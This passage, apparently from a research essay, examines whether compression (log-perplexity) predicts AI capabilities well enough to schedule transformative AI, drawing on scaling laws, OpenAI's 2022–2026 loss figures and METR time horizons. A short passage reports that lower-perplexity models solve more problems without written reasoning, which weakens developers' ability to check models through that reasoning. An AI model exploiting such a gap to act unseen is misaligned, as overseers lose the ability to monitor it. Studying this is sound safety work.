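Long and colleagues also trained models on audio, and these compressed 16-bit recordings better than FLAC. At 24 bits, which recording studios use, FLAC again did better, by 1.63 to 1.48. The researchers suggest that much of the additional detail at 24 bits is noise too faint to hear, which FLAC may already encode almost perfectly. A compression score counts every bit equally, including those that carry no meaning, so on data with many such bits it can rank FLAC, a simple program that nobody thinks is intelligent, above a much more capable system.

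### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how well 31 public base models compress text with how well they perform on benchmarks. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode each character of recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They counted bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, and they chose recent text because the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They then ran the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, testing specialised models only in their own field.

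Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and a model's score was typically about three percentage points from the line. But the correlation depended on the kind of text, and was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code.

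Later work on coding confirms the connection but finds that it is logarithmic rather than linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, first repeated the earlier coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that some models could solve the problems but gave their answers in the wrong format, while others had trained on material resembling the tests. After giving every model the same brief training in how to format answers, and testing more programming languages and tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. A straight line fitted to the scores themselves had twice the error.

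The choice between a straight line and a logarithmic curve affects predicted dates. On a straight line, if one improvement in compression raises a score from 40 to 50, the next equal improvement raises it to 60. On the logarithmic curve, the next improvement again multiplies the score by 1.25, to 62.5. A planner who used the straight line would expect capabilities later than they would arrive, and the error would grow. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100 percent. Xuyang and colleagues say that their fit is not accurate enough to calculate a model's ability from its compression.

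Neither study shows that better compression caused the better scores. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions a similar claim by OpenAI, asking how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models improves over time.

A model can also compress data well but perform a task badly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on copying long strings of zeros and ones. It proves that if a common type of language model copies one endless string correctly and confidently, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Log-perplexity is an average, so one wrong digit among thousands hardly affects it, but the copy is still wrong. Many real tasks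 are like this, such as a bank transfer, which a single wrong digit can ruin.

Veličković and colleagues also show that confidence can matter more than accuracy. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80 percent. Its log-perplexity is 0.72 bits. A second model answers 90 percent correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9 percent. Its log-perplexity is 1.00 bits, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so it compresses worse than the first model even though it is right more often.

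*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains another gap. Developers often have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or train it further on the attempts that succeed. Both methods work only if a good answer turns up within a reasonable number of attempts. A hundred attempts will produce at least one good answer about 63 percent of the time if each has a 1 in 100 chance of success, but only about 1 percent of the time if the chance is 1 in 10,000. The average loss doesn't show which probability applies to a given problem. In an experiment on finding paths through networks, the model that compressed best could be a worse choice for repeated attempts than one that compressed less well.

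Their main theoretical result is more favourable to Wissner-Gross. They proved, under certain assumptions, that training a model to predict the next token also makes it assign reasonable probability to good answers, and that this can happen faster than the loss improves. Compression may therefore still be a good training objective where it is a poor metric.

### Whether compression produces intelligence

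The most direct test of whether compression produces intelligence uses very little data. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, built to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every object one square to the right, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

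CompressARC is not trained before it sees a puzzle. It starts with random parameters and adjusts them for about twenty minutes to find a short description of that one puzzle, with the answer left open. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every square, so the answer that comes with a short description is likely to be right. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles, while a more conventional network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written by the competition's organisers, calls such generalisation from so small a network remarkable. The work won third place in the competition's paper awards.

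CompressARC's performance also depended on its network, which Liao and Gu designed by hand to suit these puzzles. For example, the network treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle in the same way as the original. They used the benchmark's practice puzzles to improve the design. They also list a brute-force search for rules that solved 40 percent of a separate set of puzzles with no training. CompressARC shows that pressure to compress can produce some problem-solving ability when people have built in the right assumptions, but not how much ability a given amount of compression produces.

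The evidence shows that compression correlates with test scores among base models, at least when the text suits the test. It also makes it likely that training to compress produces much of their ability. Scheduling the arrival of transformative AI depends on that causal claim and on a stable relation between the amount of compression and the amount of capability. The evidence does not yet establish that relation. Scheduling does not require compression and intelligence to be identical, so Wissner-Gross could drop the claim that they are and keep his argument. He probably should, because several objections to that claim are strong.

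### Acting, reasoning and the choice of data

Compression is about predicting what will happen, but an intelligent being also has to decide what to do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built this into a formal definition of intelligence in 2007. Hutter had earlier described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in words that Huang and colleagues quote. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

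Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate with rewards of limited size. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more, as simple programs do for Solomonoff. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Compression determines how much each environment counts, but the agent earns its score by acting.

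The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, and a program that contains them can predict exactly which position will follow from any move, but this doesn't enable it to choose good moves. Wissner-Gross could reply that a program that compressed the games of grandmasters would have to predict good moves, and could then play them. That reply works as long as the data contain the skill. But DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without any human games to compress.

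Step-by-step reasoning is a more practical difficulty for equating intelligence with compression. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. But in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 post for OpenAI, he concedes that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers greatly increases its capabilities without lowering its perplexity. That could not happen if intelligence were the same thing as compression measured in this way. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes most of the company's progress in that time to reasoning and other training after the base model.

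Pachocki answers that reasoning draws out abilities that compression has already put into the model. In his account, GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's models to compress well enough to use written reasoning productively, which led the company to develop the technique. This is plausible, and it preserves the claim that compression produces intelligence. Someone who holds that intelligence is compression could go further and measure compression after letting the model reason about each token before predicting it. A model that worked out the next line of a proof would presumably predict it better. But developers do not report that measure, and it would depend on how long they let the model think.

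Either way, reasoning makes scheduling harder. Suppose again that transformative AI is five doublings of computing power away, with the best model at 0.80 bits per character and the threshold at 0.70. If someone finds a better way for models to reason, and AI becomes transformative at 0.74 instead, only three doublings are needed. The date then depends on both how well a model compresses and how well developers use it, and a planner who measured only compression would not see the change coming.

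A planner also has to choose what to compress. OpenAI reports losses on its internal code, and Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The obvious remedy is a mixture of texts. Huang and colleagues found that a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either alone on mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs. For transformative AI, however, nobody knows the right mixture. Much of what people do at work, such as running a laboratory or negotiating a contract, is only partly recorded in text.

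### Landauer's principle

In The Innermost Loop, Wissner-Gross calls the heat from data centres "the latent heat of the squeeze", citing Landauer's principle. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer's principle applies to erasing information, and lossless compression erases none because the recipient can recover the original exactly. In theory, a computer could compress data losslessly with arbitrarily little energy. Training a model does erase information, since the computer constantly overwrites old values with new ones, but the minimum energy required is tiny. Erasing a training set of 15 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, would require less than a millionth of a joule.

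Actual chips use far more energy. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased 32 bits, the chip would be using nearly eight million times Landauer's minimum. In practice the ratio is higher, because chips seldom run at full speed.

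This heat also doesn't behave like latent heat. Melting a gram of ice always takes the same amount of energy, about 334 joules, whatever stove one uses. A developer who repeated a training run on chips that were twice as efficient would get the same model with half the heat. The heat therefore depends on the hardware, and engineers can reduce it a great deal before they reach a physical limit. Electricity still limits how many chips a developer can run, but a planner cannot use Landauer's principle to calculate how much compression a power station will make possible. She has to learn from experiments how loss falls as computing power grows.

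## Predicting compression and the capabilities that come with it

A developer that plans to double its computing power can now predict fairly well how far its next model's loss will fall, but it is much worse at predicting what that model will be able to do. Anyone who wants to schedule transformative AI has to make both predictions years ahead.

### How loss depends on size and data

Researchers predict loss with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and then extend to larger ones. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and found that the loss L was close to

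L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because some text is impossible to predict, such as the telephone number a stranger is about to write down. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as size and data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling a model's size cuts the size term by 21 percent, and doubling its data cuts the data term by 18 percent.

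The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model that took about as much computing power to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was smaller and learned from more text. The table applies the formula to both models and to two hypothetical ones with Chinchilla's proportions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
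| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much. The first such increase lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next by only 0.06. The data may also run short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only about twice what the largest model in the table would need.

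The published formula was wrong in a way that would have misled a planner. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recovered many of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula to them. They noticed that Hoffmann's team had claimed a precision that would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their fit has a higher floor (E = 1.82) and a data penalty that shrinks faster. It predicts nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.97, but for the model ten times larger it predicts 1.89 instead of 1.81.

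Suppose a planner wants a loss 0.09 lower than Chinchilla's. This takes about 21 times as much computing power according to the published fit, and about 120 times according to the corrected fit. If computing power doubles every six months, the planner should expect to wait a little over two years by the published fit and nearly three and a half by the corrected one.

A developer can reduce this kind of error by running its own small experiments just before a large training run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, according to the model's 2023 technical report. It fitted a simpler formula, in which loss depends only on computing power and has a floor, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the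 training data. The prediction was very accurate.

This is strong evidence for the second premise, that compression responds predictably to inputs people control, but only over the length of a training run. OpenAI's engineers had already decided how to train GPT-4 and how much computing power to use. Over several years, AI developers change their methods and data, and each change can alter the numbers in the formula. Developers can't use the formula to predict when someone will invent a better method.

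### OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses for more than four years of its base models in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also proposes common limits on development. Companies usually keep these numbers secret. The table takes its values from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that transcribes OpenAI's plot. Two models in the same row share a value on the plot.

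| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Ability marked on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better when it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
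| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programming |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Expert cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | |

If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The log-perplexities are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, but the gap doesn't measure how much better the models are, because code is easier to predict than most writing.

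The loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It then fell about fifteen times as fast, by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A forecaster who had known the values at the time and extended them in a straight line would have done badly. The line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reaches 0.70 in early 2026, when OpenAI's best new model was at 0.871. The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 reaches 0.70 in 2046, and the line through GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it in about April 2027. The forecast date moved about twenty years later and then about twenty years earlier, with the same target and measure.

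OpenAI might have done better, since it knew its own plans. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work. A company can decide when to buy chips and how many researchers to hire, but not when the research will succeed. The post includes no earlier forecast of the losses, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI expected the fall in 2026.

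The plateau was partly a choice. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI charged thirty times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and its next model's loss was back above 0.90. OpenAI didn't release a model that beat GPT-4.5's loss until a year later. It could evidently compress better during the plateau and decided that the improvement wasn't worth the cost. This is awkward for the event view, because it means people had some control over the pace. The decision would also have misled an outside forecaster who took the losses of released models as a record of what was possible.

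Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see them plotted against the computing power used in training. That plot would be much more useful for scheduling. If the loss fell because each model used ten times as much computing power as the one before, a planner could buy more and expect the loss to keep falling. If it fell because of a few good ideas, the planner would have to guess when researchers would have more of them. OpenAI credits both but doesn't say how much each contributed.

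### How far to trust the figures

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Because the snapshot is fixed, the loss can't have fallen just because the company's programmers started writing more predictable code. But a developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that may produce future gains.

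Changes in how models divide text into tokens also make their losses harder to compare. Suppose two models each compress a file to 900 units of information. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other uses longer tokens and needs only 950, its loss is 0.95. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published values may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the table suggests. But the loss also changed little between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and a single switch in 2024 can't explain that or the fall in 2026.

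Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes each measurement less certain. Still, OpenAI tested all the models on the same code, and the loss fell eight times in a row after GPT-4.1, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A systematic error is harder to rule out. For example, recent models' training data might resemble the test code more closely than earlier models' data did.

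With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokens. A model from another company can therefore also achieve a low loss on OpenAI's code. But one score from one date can't confirm the shape of the curve. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, says that comparing more companies may require other test data, and measuring loss per byte of text because the companies use different tokens.

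The most serious gap for anyone making a schedule is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this code. OpenAI expects further important capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, so it must be assuming that the floor is lower than that. The computing power needed to reach that range depends heavily on how much lower the floor is. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.15, roughly as the published Chinchilla fit implies, and that OpenAI's methods stay the same. Then going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 takes about 6 times as much computing power if the floor is 0.50, 24 times if it is 0.60 and 200 times if it is 0.65.

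Pachocki adds that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible, since the patterns left to learn are presumably the hardest. But then a planner can't assume that every 0.01 reduction in loss brings the same gain, and can't correct for the difference without knowing the floor.

### Which abilities came at which loss

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes. OpenAI's series seems to offer a way to predict this beforehand. In Pachocki's account, the company's models could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, could use written reasoning well at about 0.91, and acquired what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical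 problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model at about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results one after another.

Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the plot, went further, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where. People outside OpenAI could hardly have tried, since they had never seen the scale. People at OpenAI had used log-perplexity for years, but Pachocki does not claim that any of them predicted the levels.

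Some of the levels are vague even in hindsight. The post puts the important advance in cybersecurity below 0.8, while the plot marks expert cybersecurity at GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 0.828. That difference is slightly larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

The Millennium Prize problem does not appear on the plot either. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the motion of fluids. In this version, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, all copies of an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, will consider a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if the proof is correct, the base model's loss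 explains the result only in part, because a single copy of the same model might have failed.

OpenAI's models from 2025 provide a better test of whether loss determines ability. GPT-4.5's loss on code, measured as log-perplexity, was 0.876, close to the 0.871 that the plot marks for useful programming a year later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Its loss was higher, at 0.902, but OpenAI reported that it did far better than GPT-4.5 on a benchmark of repairs to real software.

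Models with almost the same loss can also differ on broader tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its successor o3 have almost identical losses in the table, 0.904 and 0.902, but o1 scored 142.7 on the index and o3 scored 147.1, a difference larger than the margin of error. That gain of 4.4 points took four months, while the index rose by 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that progress on the index sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes.

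These results are compatible with Pachocki's view that developers have to draw out the abilities a model gains in pretraining, since they may not yet have done so for GPT-4.5. But if he is right, a loss threshold marks the point at which an ability becomes available to developers who know how to use it, and learning how may take months or years. It is also hard to attribute a finished model's abilities to pretraining alone. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits that model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

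A model with a lower loss is also not necessarily more useful. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest loss of any model OpenAI has released, but most of the feedback on it has been negative, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. An employer may prefer a model that is worse at hard problems but does what she asked, and whether AI is transformative depends on its effect on the economy.

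OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is the closest anyone has come to specifying the level of compression that the third premise requires. A model at 0.69 would be about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The internal model at 0.732 is 0.032 above the top of the window, which is less than OpenAI's improvement between July and September 2026. But Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He extrapolates the window from recent progress and gives no calculation. He also uses "transformative" for striking abilities in particular fields, which could appear without changing the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

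### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent" for such abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time, while the next largest, with 13 billion, did so less than 10 percent of the time.

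Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. If the right answer is 1,593 and a model answers 1,583, it gets no credit, the same as if every digit were wrong. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for getting closer to the right answer.

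Smooth improvement at each step can look like a jump on a task with many steps. Suppose a model must get 100 steps right in a row and has the same independent chance, p, of getting each one right. It completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Expected successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 73 |
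| 99.9% | 90% | 181 |

Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no change as per-step accuracy rose from 90 to 95 percent, and then a sudden new ability at 99 percent. They could have predicted the jump by recording each step, because they would have seen steady improvement.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A company gets little value from software that does 95 steps of a payroll correctly and then pays everyone the wrong amount. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that some jumps are predictable, which helps with scheduling, but planners can predict a jump this way only if they know how many steps the task has and can measure the model's accuracy on each.

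In real tasks, the chance of success also varies from step to step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on long sequences of simple operations and found that they made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. Correcting errors can also greatly improve a model's results. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right but finds and repairs four out of five of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99 percent, and completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time instead of 0.6 percent. When models become able to complete a long task can therefore depend on how well they check their own work, which first-attempt accuracy doesn't measure.

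When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted the loss and also used a smoother score to predict how well the model would solve a set of short programming problems. The score was the average logarithm of the success rate, which OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. This worked well for most of the problems, though OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest.

In another test in the same report, models had to say whether a bet had been wise, in cases where a good bet had lost or a bad one had won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because their answers increasingly depended on the bet's result, but GPT-4 got nearly every answer right. Giving partial credit could not have revealed that improvement beforehand, because the trend before GPT-4 was downward.

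### Predicting test scores from loss

Scheduling by compression involves predicting a model's loss from the inputs, and then its ability from the loss. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues followed these steps in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained a set of small models with about 1 percent of the computing power used to train two larger models, then used the small models' results to predict the larger models' scores. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores. Other benchmarks were harder to predict, particularly those on which a model's score fluctuated during training.

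Results as good as these may be unusual. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on the relation between loss and test scores in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, scores jumped, showed no clear pattern, or got worse as the loss improved. Small changes, such as using different text to measure the loss, could turn a predictable task into an unpredictable one. This is worse for a planner than an ordinary margin of error, because the planner may not know in advance whether a task will be predictable.

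It may be better to leave loss out. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the amount of training. It finds this more reliable than predicting the loss first and then using it to predict the score, because the errors from the two steps add up. The largest model tested had 17 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If the result holds for the largest models, developers may be able to predict abilities without Wissner-Gross's measure of progress.

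The best support for using loss comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same mixture of text. Models with equal losses got about the same scores, whatever their size. On several benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The threshold remained even when the researchers gave partial credit, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not seem to cover every case.

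The 2.2 threshold cannot be applied to OpenAI's losses, which are below 1 because OpenAI measures them on different text with different tokens. Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models with losses above and below it. A planner could reasonably use such a threshold to predict when the next model trained on the same data would acquire a known ability, but could not use it to find the threshold for an ability that no model has shown.

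OpenAI has reported one such trend at the frontier. According to 日本時事新聞, its researchers found in November 2026 that models with lower perplexity solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The company uses written reasoning to check what its models are doing, and it expects this to become harder as pretraining improves. Developers can track this ability as it grows because they already know what it is and can test every model for it, which they can't do for the unknown abilities that Pachocki expects.

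### Phase transitions

Wissner-Gross compares the formation of concepts inside a model to steam condensing into water. Such a change can be sudden and still be predictable. An engineer who knows the temperature at which steam condenses, and how fast it is cooling, can work out when the first droplets will appear. At sea level steam condenses at 100°C, so if it cools from 150°C by 2 degrees a minute, she can expect droplets after 25 minutes. In La Paz, where lower air pressure reduces the condensation temperature to about 88°C, they would take about 31 minutes.

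Someone who had never seen steam condense could watch the thermometer fall steadily without knowing that anything was about to happen. Physicists know transition temperatures from experiments or tested theories. Researchers have no theory that gives the loss at which a language model will learn to prove theorems, and OpenAI found the level of about 0.76 by reaching it. Wissner-Gross gives a reason to expect jumps but not the points at which they occur, and jumps at unknown points would make the date harder to predict than gradual progress would.

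Knowing the point at which a change can happen may not be enough to predict when it will happen, either. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a speck of dust or a knock starts it freezing. Grokking, in which a network learns to handle new examples long after it has mastered its training examples, seems similar. Wissner-Gross bases his proposed experiment on it. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small network on a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. It got its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on new ones. An observer who saw only its results would have had little reason to keep waiting for it to improve.

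Wissner-Gross's answer is to look inside the model, and a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues supports him. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which sums wrap around after reaching a fixed number. The network converts the numbers into rotations and combines the rotations. They then went back through the training and saw this mechanism grow gradually, well before the network started to get new examples right. But they had to study a finished network to learn what to look for. Researchers could use their measures to anticipate the same change in another network, but not a change nobody had seen before.

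Some transitions recur reliably in language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that models develop components called induction heads, which detect when a sequence is repeating and continue it as before. These form during a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened in every model they studied with more than one layer, so a developer who has seen it in small models can expect it in a large one. Developers can't study the arrival of transformative AI in small models first, because small models don't cause a smaller version of an industrial revolution. OpenAI will probably find out which capabilities come at 0.68 to 0.70 by training a model that reaches that range.

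## Measuring progress and turning a trend into a date

A planner who can't work out a model's abilities from its loss can test them directly and track how fast they improve. The fourth premise of the scheduling argument is that people can measure progress well enough to tell how far they are from transformative AI. Forecasters mostly rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It expresses what an AI can do as a length of human working time.

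### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering and related fields, all scored automatically. For example, a person needs a few seconds to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

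METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. It took the length of a task to be the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary one. The researchers then had each model try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

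Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β to the model's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

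Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of an hour and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. By its curve, it has a 20 percent chance of completing a five-hour task, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 17 seconds. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

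A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance of success on each one. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of similar length and failed every time on another third.

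The table gives METR's 50 percent horizons for some leading models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to a quarter. It published all but the last two values in the table before that correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
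| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

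### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

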